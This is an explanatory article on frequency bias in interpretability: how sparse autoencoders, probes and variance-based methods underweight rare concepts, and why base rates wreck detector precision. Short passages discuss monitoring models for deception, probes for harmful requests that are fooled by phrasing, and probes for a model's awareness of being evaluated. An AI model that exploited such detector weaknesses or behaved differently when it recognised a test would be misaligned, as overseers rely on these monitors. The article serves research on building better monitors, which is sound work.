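# Frequency bias in interpretability methods

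## What is frequency bias in interpretability, and where does it enter?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies what a neural network represents and how it computes its outputs. Frequency bias is a method's tendency to report a pattern because it is common rather than because it matters to the question asked. Most interpretability methods average over a body of text, count examples or rank items by size, and in ordinary text a small number of words and phrases make up much of what is averaged, counted or ranked. A method can therefore miss a rare concept that the network represents well, where a "concept" is something in the world or in text that a model may represent, such as a London borough or a lie. This worries people who want to use interpretability for safety, because some of what they most want to detect, such as a model deceiving its user, may be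 rare in the data they study.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) coined the term "frequency bias" in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*. They used it for sparse autoencoders, whose explanations they found full of repeated wording where a topic would have been more useful. Here the term covers any interpretability method in which frequency can be mistaken for relevance.

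### Models and tools

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a "word or word fragment" (Google DeepMind, 2024). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to a running total called the residual stream, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) likens to a shared memory. The model then converts the final total into a score for every token that might come next. The intermediate numbers are called activations. People can't interpret them directly because a model represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

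A probe is a small classifier that detects a labelled concept from a model's activations. To build one for London, a researcher collects passages that do and do not mention London, records the model's activations on them, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations but, as Sawant and Krejčí point out, not that the model uses it.

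A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites the activations at each token as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and each entry is a feature. In symbols, with x for the activations, b for a fixed offset, dᵢ for the direction belonging to feature i and fᵢ(x) for the strength with which that feature fires:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Training adjusts the dictionary to minimize the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on total firing strength, averaged over all the tokens in the data. The penalty keeps most features silent at any one token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) fitted dictionaries of up to 34 million features to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Fewer than 300 features fired on an average token. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never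 fired and are called dead; the rest are called alive.

Nothing guarantees that a feature matches a concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When SAEs with 131,000 features were trained on one part of the model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared across different starts.

Features also come without names, so researchers usually guess a feature's meaning by reading its top-activating examples, the passages on which it fires most strongly. Templeton and colleagues drew their illustrations from the top twenty texts per feature, and identified one for the Golden Gate Bridge this way. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objected that this feature mostly fires on text unrelated to the bridge, so the label describes only its strongest firings.

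The remaining tools deal with causes. An attribution is a score for how much an input token or an internal component contributed to an output. For example, Templeton and colleagues estimate how much switching off a feature would change the probability of one next word relative to another. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. They typically look for one by replacing a component's activation with its value from a different prompt and measuring the change in the output. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that return a single circuit for a whole task from those that return a separate graph for each prompt. Both kinds require someone to choose the prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this choice as part of what an explanation is, so that a mechanistic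 account always holds relative to a behavior and a distribution of examples.

### Zipf's law

Ordinary text roughly follows Zipf's law, meaning that the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. In the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of about a million words of American English, "the" makes up nearly 7% of all words and "of", the second most common, makes up a little over 3.5%.

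Zipf's law is only approximate. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of it to 31,075 Project Gutenberg texts, and the best version passed a statistical test on about 40% of them. The departure from the law makes the imbalance worse among very rare words, where *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws are Determined by the Expansion* describes a second, steeper slope, with frequency falling faster than the inverse square of the rank.

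Even under the plain rule, most items have very little data. In a vocabulary of a million items that followed it exactly, the 1,000 most common would account for 52% of all occurrences, and the 900,000 rarest would together account for 16%.

It is less certain whether concepts follow the same curve as words. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, assumes by default that they do and cites earlier work on power laws in natural data. Templeton and colleagues mention Zipf's law only as speculation. The evidence for short phrases is direct. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) measured how often short token sequences occur in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and found many that were over a million times more likely than their baseline.

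An average over such data weights each item by its frequency. If an SAE initially has the same size of error on "the", which makes up 7% of tokens, as on a concept that appears on one token in a million, then cutting the error on "the" by 1% improves the average 700 times as much as eliminating the error on the rare concept. Frequency also biases rankings, because a common item has more chances to produce an extreme value. If a feature fires with the same range of strengths on a common phrase and on a rare topic, and the phrase occurs a hundred times as often, then on average 19.8 of the feature's twenty strongest examples will show the phrase.

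### One token in a million

The same arithmetic applies to any detector, whether it is a probe or a single feature used as an alarm. A detector's recall is the share of real cases that raise an alarm, and its precision is the share of alarms that are right. The base rate, a property of the data, is the share of tokens, texts or cases in which the thing being detected occurs.

Take a concept with a base rate of one token in a million, and a detector with 99% recall that raises a false alarm on 0.1% of all other tokens. A billion tokens contain 1,000 real cases, of which the detector flags 990. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,999,000 tokens, which comes to 999,999 false alarms. Of 1,000,989 alarms, 990 are right, or about one in a thousand. In general:

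precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

On a test set in which half the tokens were real cases, this detector's precision would be 99.9%, which is excellent by the usual standards. For half its detections to be correct on the original data, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million, a thousand times lower than it is. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the detector classifies 99.9% of tokens correctly and a detector that never fired would score even higher, at 99.9999%.

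How often a detector is right when it fires also depends on the unit of counting. If each occurrence of the concept falls in a different thousand-token document, one document in a thousand contains it. A detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate *per document* would be right about half the time it fired. But it would also be a much better detector than the one above, which averages roughly one false alarm per document.

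### Frequent in which data?

A base rate depends on the dataset it is measured in, and up to four base rates can be relevant at once. They are often conflated in discussions of rare concepts.

One source of frequency bias is the model's training data. How often a concept appears there may affect how well the model represents it. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* that this frequency correlates with how closely a simple linear map reproduces a model's recall of facts such as capital cities.

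Frequency bias can also enter through the data that researchers use to fit the interpretability tool. Each SAE in *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection from Google DeepMind, was fitted on 4 to 16 billion tokens. If concepts occurred at the same base rate in that sample, a one-in-a-million concept would appear 4,000 to 16,000 times, and a one-in-a-billion concept 4 to 16 times. That assumption often fails. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* studied the "refusal direction" in a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. This is a direction in the model's activations linked to turning requests down. SAEs fitted on web text could not reconstruct it from a few interpretable features, but SAEs fitted on chat data could. This is the right kind of comparison because it changes frequencies in the SAE's data while holding those in the model's training data fixed, so the model's training data cannot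 explain the difference. However, the results are interim and cover only one small model.

The data used to inspect or score a tool can also differ. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Neuron 221 appeared to respond to the meanings of songs in Quora questions, to dates or historical events in Wikipedia, and mostly to people taking things out of pockets and briefcases in novels. Across four text collections, the team found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They annotated only 25 neurons, but a control supports the result, because random directions in the activation space produced apparent patterns about as often as real neurons did (82% of the time against 80%). A clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is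 therefore weak evidence of what the neuron encodes in general.

Inspection data even affects the count of dead features. Templeton and colleagues classed a feature as dead if it did not fire across a sample of ten million tokens. A feature that fired only on a concept found once in a hundred million tokens would have about a 90% chance of being classed as dead, however well it worked.

The last body of data is what the model processes in deployment, which determines how many false alarms a monitor will raise. This data can differ greatly from the text used to build the tool. For example, the data for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries contained no conversations in the format that the assistant used with its users. Some features still fired reliably on such conversations, so a mismatch does not necessarily make a tool useless. The base rate in deployment may also be the hardest to estimate,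 because there are no recorded cases of a behavior that no one has yet caught in use.

Separating these frequencies in practice takes care. When Templeton and colleagues checked their dictionaries for chemical elements, the elements that appear often in text almost always had a feature and those that seldom appear did not. The cutoff depended on the dictionary's size. But the SAEs' training data closely resembled the model's, so, as the team acknowledges, the result doesn't show whether the model's exposure to an element or the SAE's made the difference.

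### Three different complaints

Saying that a method "misses" a rare concept can mean that the model represents the concept weakly, that the tool fails to find a representation that exists, or that the tool finds it but the report people read leaves it out. These problems need largely different remedies. A better dictionary cannot recover a concept the model never learned, and training the SAE for longer does not help if it already has the feature but the feature appears too far down a ranked list for readers to see.

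London's boroughs are the clearest example of a tool falling short. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them when asked and could name tens of individual streets in many of them, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. Weak representation in the model is unlikely to explain the gap. However, an SAE may still describe a borough that lacks its own feature through a combination of other features, just as one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together pick out New York City.

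In other cases, it is harder to tell where the bias enters. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) searched an SAE for a feature matching birds with purple underparts, which very few photographs in its dataset show. None of the four retrieved images showed purple underparts, and the paper attributes this to the SAE having too few examples to learn from. That explanation is correct only if the underlying vision model represents purple underparts. Merullo and colleagues ask more generally whether linear representations of common concepts are more prevalent in models or just easier to identify.

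A dictionary can contain a useful feature that gets lost in the report. Templeton and colleagues analyzed the prompt *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels*, which the model continues with "sad". When they ranked features by attribution, the top two concerned the wish to be alone and sadness, which makes sense of the answer. They also ranked features by average activation, setting aside several that fire on the marker at the start of the text. The wish to be alone stayed on top, but sadness dropped out of the top three, replaced by a feature for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and one for the word "alone". The choice of ranking therefore decided whether a reader would see the sadness feature. This ranking is by size within one prompt, so corpus frequency is not directly the cause, but the effect is the same in that the reader sees features for words instead of one for an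 inference.

### When the common answer is the right one

A report full of common patterns can still be correct, because frequency can be a true fact about the model. Common words may well describe what a layer mostly does, but the same report may be useless for finding out whether the model ever does some particular thing.

Language models treat common and rare words differently, though how much depends on the grammatical construction. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and varies how rare the words are. On one set of passive sentences, average accuracy across seven models fell from 80.4% with common words to 65.8% with the rarest. On a set built around causative verbs, it barely changed, from 73.8% to 74.1%. If an interpretability method showed that models handle passives worse with rare words, that result would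 therefore be correct.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) uses "frequency bias" for a property of models rather than of interpretability methods. Reward models are networks that score responses, and developers use them to train language models to give answers that people prefer. When the prompt asked for the best thing, more common words received higher scores in all ten reward models tested. When the analysis controlled for how positive each word is, the relation held in two of the ten models for "best" and in eight for "worst". Because this bias belongs to the reward model, a faithful interpretability method should reveal it.

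Frequency bias often comes from both the data and the model. Dooms and Wilhelm studied a public SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and estimated that 35% to 45% of its features mainly reconstruct common single tokens. They attribute this partly to the imbalanced training sample. But they also found that the last three tokens of a text alone are generally enough to approximate the model's activations, even in its deeper layers. The SAE's many features for common tokens are therefore partly an artifact of the data and partly an accurate description of GPT-2.

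## Are rare concepts weaker in the model itself?

Rare concepts are probably somewhat weaker in the model itself, but much of their apparent weakness comes from how researchers measure them. A concept can look weak in a network's activations because the network represents it weakly, or because the network represents it at full strength on so few inputs that it barely affects an average.

### Networks trained on rare and common properties

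These two explanations are hard to separate in a language model, because nobody has a full list of what the model has learned. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann avoided this problem in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) by training small networks on tasks they designed. In their frequency experiment, each network received a string of binary inputs and was trained to report four independent yes-or-no properties through separate outputs. Two properties were easy because the network could read the answer directly from the input, and two were hard because it had to compute whether an odd number of certain inputs were switched on. One easy and one hard property were present in 50% of the examples, and the other two in 10%. The researchers trained networks with four hidden layers on 32,768 examples and repeated the experiment from 32 random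 starts.

The trained networks output all four properties without error on new data. To measure how strongly the last hidden layer represented each property, the team fitted a linear regression predicting the layer's activations from the property's value and calculated the share of the total variance it explained. At each level of difficulty, the rarer property explained less variance than the more common one. Someone studying only the activations might conclude that the rare properties mattered less to the task, although the task required the network to output all four.

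### How variance depends on frequency

Part of this result is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a property shifts the activations by a distance a in some direction when it is present, and that it is present on a fraction p of inputs. The average shift is then pa. Inputs with the property lie (1 − p)a above the average, and inputs without it lie pa below, so the property contributes:

variance = p·(1 − p)²a² + (1 − p)·p²a² = p(1 − p)a²

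A property that shifts the network's activations by a distance a when present contributes 0.25a² to their variance if it is present in half the data, and 0.09a² if it is present in a tenth. Lampinen and colleagues drew their test data with the same frequencies as their training data, so a rare property would have explained only 36% as much variance as a common one even if the network had represented both at the same size. A larger gap would be evidence that the network itself represents rare properties more weakly, but the team does not separate this effect from the effect of frequency in its account of the experiment.

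When p is very small, the variance is close to pa². A concept that occurs on one token in a million would have to shift the activations 500 times as far as one that occurs on half of all tokens to contribute the same variance. Any method that ranks by variance therefore ranks by frequency too, unless differences in size outweigh it. (Above one half the relationship reverses, and something present on 99% of tokens contributes as little as something present on 1%.)

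Principal component analysis is the clearest example of a method that favors common concepts, because it looks for the directions of greatest variance, and researchers usually discard the rest. Representational similarity analysis compares two systems, such as a network and a brain, by checking whether the same pairs of inputs lie far apart in both. If a property occurs in one input in a thousand, 99.8% of random pairs do not differ in it, so it has little influence on the comparison. Reconstruction losses also give rare concepts little weight. If a sparse autoencoder leaves out a concept entirely and uses its fixed offset to cover the concept's average contribution, its mean squared error rises by only p(1 − p)a², where p is the fraction of inputs that contain the concept and a is the size of the concept's contribution when present. The increase is small for rare concepts, and this affects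 which concepts the autoencoder learns first.

Lampinen and colleagues showed how misleading this can be, though they studied differences in difficulty rather than frequency. When they kept only the top two principal components of one network's activations, the network could still identify an easy property perfectly, but its accuracy on a hard one fell to chance and did not recover until they kept at least four components. In their similarity analysis, two networks that computed the same kind of hard function could be less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy functions.

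### Does late learning weaken a representation?

The experiments on difficulty also give clearer evidence that networks themselves represent some things more weakly. Every property was present equally often, so differences in p cannot explain the results. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up article, reports that an easy property explained over 50% of the variance in one such network and a hard one only about 5%. At equal frequency, a tenfold gap in variance means the easy property shifted the activations about three times as far. An intervention supports this reading, because a smaller push on the activations was enough to flip the network's answer about the hard property.

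Part of the gap arises because networks learn easy properties first. When the researchers trained a network on the hard property before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. Another part arises because a network can compute a complicated property in several ways, which produce different activations. For example, it can compute "exactly one of A and B" by combining "A or B" with "not both", or by combining "A without B" with "B without A". The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard property first and also counted the variance due to every pattern of its inputs. They could count this variance only because they knew which inputs mattered, which researchers usually do not know for a concept in a language model.

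If rarity weakens a representation, the most likely reason is that the model learns rare properties late, since common properties drive more of the updates during training. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks on 512 artificial properties whose frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law. The rare properties took a long time to learn and had little effect on the loss, so the networks were still changing internally well after their overall performance had leveled off. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that language models learn rare tokens substantially later than frequent ones.

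The claim that late learning leaves rare concepts with smaller representations in language models is still an extrapolation. Lampinen and colleagues tested frequency only in small feedforward networks, and a rate of 10% is very far from one in a million. They tested difficulty more widely, in transformers (the architecture behind language models) and in image networks, and found exceptions. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than color, although color was easier to learn. Some feedforward networks slightly favored the hard property when trained with both a common optimizer and dropout, which randomly disables neurons. The direction of the effect therefore needs to be measured in each model.

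### Is it a bias if the difference is real?

One objection to the word "bias" is that a method is reporting a fact when it shows that a network gives more of its variance to one property than to another. Lampinen and colleagues accept that such differences reflect real differences in what the network computes and have real consequences, such as how hard one must push the activations to change its behavior. But they argue that common analyses still lead people to biased conclusions about the system. This seems right, and it places the error in the inference that a property matters little because it explains little variance.

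Ignoring variance would not solve the problem. A network with two yes-or-no outputs can use at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer to produce them, so an analysis that weighted all dimensions equally would mostly describe noise. Causal experiments help, but researchers tend to use the same variance-based tools to choose what to intervene on. They may confirm that a high-variance direction affects behavior and never test the low-variance ones.

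### Why frequent words were harder to identify in BERT

An older result seems to suggest the opposite. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) studied BERT, where a word's activations vary with the surrounding sentence. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish 1,000 words using one example of each, then tested them on ten more examples per word. The error rate was 3% for words that occurred 100 to 1,000 times in BERT's training data and 40% for words that occurred more than ten million times.

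Frequent words were harder to identify partly because their occurrences were more spread out. In a sample of 500 words, the radius of the smallest sphere enclosing ten occurrences of a word rose with the logarithm of the word's frequency (a correlation of 0.63). Common words also tend to have more meanings, which may contribute. The classifiers misidentified words with more than ten dictionary senses 34% of the time, compared with 4% for words with only one.

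The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Zhou and colleagues measured how tightly the occurrences of one word cluster and how easily a classifier can separate them from other words. Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of the variation across a whole dataset a property accounts for. A rare word can form a tight cluster far from all others and still add almost nothing to the total variance, because it has so few tokens. A frequent word adds more because it has more occurrences and they are more scattered.

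The BERT classifiers were also given the same number of examples of every word, which removed the effect of base rates. A probe trained on natural text is still subject to that effect. But the classifiers' success with rare words shows only that BERT's activations preserve which word is present, not that BERT represents the word's meaning well.

The pattern may also depend on the part of the model. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) looked at input embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before taking context into account. In Pythia-410m, a small open language model, the embeddings of frequent tokens stayed more tightly confined during training than those of rare tokens.

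### Evidence from larger language models

Larger models give some direct evidence that rarity changes the representation itself. Merullo and colleagues also used their linear maps of factual recall to edit a model's activations so that it would give a different answer. The success rate of these edits correlated strongly with how often the two halves of a fact, such as a company and its chief executive, had appeared together in the training data (r = 0.82). On average, edits worked more than 90% of the time once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B.

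A model may still recall facts that fall below such a threshold. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and edits worked 44% of the time, but OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples in the prompt. The model could therefore recall a rare relation that lacked a clean linear form, and a method that detects only linear structure would underestimate what the model could recall. But the evidence is correlational, and rare relations may differ from common ones in other ways.

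*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a model's parameters during training, disproportionately harms rare tokens. The average training loss does not reveal this harm.

*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of how much variance a direction carries with how much the model uses it. It covers six language models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two of the 768 directions carry 90% of the variance. When Quemy kept only the 32 highest-variance directions, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 29.3 to 269. In a sample passage, the model could still predict function words such as "the" but not content words.

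Quemy then compressed the activations with a method designed to preserve the model's predictions, and measured how many dimensions each token needed. The median was 8 for the most frequent quarter of tokens and more than 128 for the rarest quarter. The method averages over text, so it could have neglected the directions that rare tokens use, but the gap barely changed when Quemy gave rare tokens more weight. Rare tokens therefore seem to need more of the model's dimensions, including many that a summary based on variance would discard.

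The same work gives an example of an average hiding rare cases. A calculation based on average error predicted that about 128 dimensions would bring GPT-2 small within 15% of its normal perplexity, but the measured number was 384 to 512. Quemy attributes the difference to rare tokens, which barely affect the average but which the model predicts much worse when the dimensions they depend on are missing.

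These results also limit what the variance formula can explain. GPT-2's two dominant directions do not track token frequency, and removing the variation along them did no harm in the sample passage. They appear to be coordinates that hold huge, nearly constant values on every token. A direction with a large enough *a* can therefore dominate a ranking by variance without representing a common or important concept. Similarly, *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) found only 4% overlap in Mistral 7B between the 128 highest-variance directions at a middle layer and the 128 that best predicted the final layer.

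Other unusually large dimensions do seem linked to frequency. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) set such dimensions to zero in several language models, and most of the models then predicted frequent tokens less often and rare ones more often. This need not conflict with Quemy's result, because setting a dimension to zero removes its average value as well as its variation, whereas Quemy left the average in place.

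It is less clear whether the concepts people look for usually lie in low-variance directions. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) located word-level concepts, such as verb forms and semantic relations, in 17 language models. The concepts tended to lie along directions in which the model's output vectors for different tokens vary little. However, random directions showed much of the same tendency, and the concepts showed it more strongly in only 13 of the 17 models. The paper also measured variance across the vocabulary, where each token normally counts once, rather than across running text. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured variance across the tokens of stories and found that concept directions varied more than random ones. The model's middle layers also shrank low-variance directions more than high-variance ones, which suggests that variance may partly reflect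 what the model preserves for later use.

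## What do base rates do to a probe?

A probe avoids some of the trouble with variance because it is trained to find a direction that separates two labelled groups, even if that direction carries little of the total variance. But it may still memorize which common words go with which label instead of detecting the intended property. And if its training data contained equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the probabilities it assigns to the concept will be far too high when the concept is rare in use.

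### Training a linear probe

A linear probe has a list of weights w, one for each number in the activations x at one layer, and an offset b. It turns the activations into a score s and then into a probability p:

s = w·x + b

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

The score is the natural logarithm of the odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)). A score of 0 means even odds, and each additional 2.3 multiplies the odds by about ten. Training adjusts the weights and offset so that the probe gives the correct label a high probability, on average over the examples. Most researchers also penalize large weights. For a property with many possible values, such as a word's part of speech, the probe has one score for each.

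### Memorizing common words

Early probes often predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that identified each word and predicted its usual label would do well without extracting any grammatical information from the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and training a second probe to predict these labels. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe should succeed at this "control task" only by memorizing each word's label.

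On the activations of ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes looked equally good on the real task, although the network could memorize far more. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's real and random scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. Reducing the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

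Common words affect a probe's accuracy most because accuracy counts every occurrence. In the million-word Zipf vocabulary described earlier, a probe that memorized labels for only the 1,000 most common words would label at least 52% of tokens correctly.

Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which may explain the probe's slightly higher accuracy there.

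*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels isolate memorization. It tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74.5% on random parts of speech. The control-task criterion ranked this probe as the least selective in the comparison, contradicting the paper's other evidence.

*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) tests for memorization without using random labels. It randomly splits the training sentences into two halves and trains the probe on one. It compares the probe's accuracy on words that occur only in that half with its accuracy on words that occur only in the other half. Words in both groups are about equally rare, so a gap in accuracy indicates memorization.

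The test used a model that translates Czech into English. A linear probe trained on context-independent word vectors from 50 sentences scored 98.5% on seen words and 74.3% on unseen ones. With 30,000 sentences, the gap shrank to about five points. For probes trained on context-dependent activations, the gap was 3.3 points with 50 sentences and disappeared with 30,000. More data and context-dependent activations reduced memorization. But the test provides almost no evidence about common words, because they appear in both halves. Even for a word that appears in only ten training sentences, the chance that all ten fall in the same half is about 1 in 512.

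### Is memorization a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues replied in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that memorization is part of knowing a language, since people have to learn words one by one. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for their selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing.

They propose measuring how much information the activations R give about a property T:

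I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before the activations are known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. An imperfect probe overestimates the remaining uncertainty, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, even if it memorizes.

Pimentel and colleagues still want a baseline, but they prefer one that uses only the word itself. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's activations yielded more information about parts of speech than fastText in only five of eleven languages, and the largest gain was under 9%. For grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in all eleven, by at most 12%. Word identity therefore accounted for most of what these probes measured.

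They acknowledge a drawback of their own definition. If every word in every sentence gets distinct activations, a sentence's activations contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would then reveal facts about the language but not about the model. They conclude that researchers need to define how *easily* a probe can extract information. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) attempts this by measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations.

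Whether memorization is a problem depends on what the probe is for. A memorized answer for "cat" is still correct when the question is whether a model distinguishes nouns from verbs. But memorizing the words in the training examples is a serious fault in a probe meant to detect a rare concept, because the next real case may use different words. A word-only baseline is informative for both purposes.

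Researchers still use control tasks and have adapted them to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it solve a task. Activations from earlier positions helped more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position. The controls shuffled labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed them.

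### Topic words and prompt format

A probe can rely on anything that is much more common in one class than in the other. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found a simple case in a dataset of human- and AI-written text. The AI texts more often ended in a period and the human texts in a space. A probe trained on this dataset responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on other text.

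One SAE feature identified sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly in English, but its AUC on French translations was only 0.64. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The feature had matched the English phrase rather than the concept of a living room, and testing it only in English could not distinguish the two.

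Probes for harmful requests show the same problem. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were at least 98% accurate on data like their training data. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. The team then replaced the harmful content of the prompts but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as harmful. When the team also rephrased these prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless, which suggests that the phrasing had caused the false positives.

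Better training data helps only partly. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words appear in both harmless and harmful requests ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). On kinds of prompts held out from training, the probes reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text. On prompts from another source, OR-Bench, the probes' AUCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier's fell to 0.64. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

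Format can skew a probe's results as much as vocabulary can. Several researchers have trained probes to detect whether a model is processing a test or a real user's request. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained one in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary chat prompts. When she rewrote chat prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests, and it missed every test prompt written in a conversational style.

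Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, and the error on rewritten chat prompts fell to 7.2%. But the test prompts came from the same four datasets as the training prompts, so the probe may have learned other differences between the datasets. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives a reason for caution, since one of its directions reached an AUC of 0.93 on one benchmark but had a median AUC of 0.49 across four.

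### Correcting for the base rate

Even a probe that reads the right concept needs a correction if the concept is rarer in use than in training. Let π be the base rate in use. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the concept is present, given activations x, are:

odds = [P(x | present) ÷ P(x | absent)] × [π ÷ (1 − π)]

The first factor says how much more typical x is of positive examples than of negative ones, and the second gives the odds before anyone looks at x. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

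log-odds = log[P(x | present) ÷ P(x | absent)] + log[π ÷ (1 − π)]

In a balanced training set π is one half, so the last term is zero and the probe's score s estimates the first term alone. To use the probe where the base rate is π, one therefore adds the missing term:

corrected score = s + log(π ÷ (1 − π))

For a base rate of one in ten thousand, the correction is log(0.0001 ÷ 0.9999), or about −9.2. It has a large effect on a case to which the balanced probe gives a 99% probability:

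| Base rate in use | Added to the score | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | −4.6 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −9.2 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −13.8 | 0.01% |

At a base rate of one in ten thousand, a probe trained on balanced data would have to output a probability above 99.99% before the concept was more likely present than absent. If the training set had a base rate π₀ other than one half, the correction also subtracts log(π₀ ÷ (1 − π₀)) from the probe's logit.

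The correction lowers every score by the same amount, so it does not change the ranking of cases or make the probe better at separating the classes. It does help people choose a threshold and interpret an alarm.

Adjusting for the base rate assumes that the probe's probabilities are accurate and that positive and negative examples look the same in use as they did in training. The second assumption failed badly in Tsatsos's work. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench because the probes scored those prompts lower, a shift that no adjustment for the base rate would have predicted.

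### Why a high AUC can hide poor precision

When positives are rare, a detector that never fires can have high accuracy, but it can't have a high AUC. However, AUC is calculated by comparing one positive with one negative at a time, so it doesn't reflect how many negatives there are.

Suppose a detector ranks 0.1% of negatives above every positive and the rest below, giving it an AUC of 0.999. At a base rate of one in ten thousand, a million cases contain 100 positives and about 1,000 negatives that outrank all of them. Any threshold low enough to catch a positive also flags those 1,000 negatives, so at most about 9% of the flagged cases are positive.

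That example is deliberately extreme, but the results are little better in a more ordinary one. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.99 means the centers are 3.3 standard deviations apart. At the same base rate as before, about 9% of alarms are correct when the threshold is set to catch half the positives, and only 0.4% are correct when it is set to catch 90% of them.

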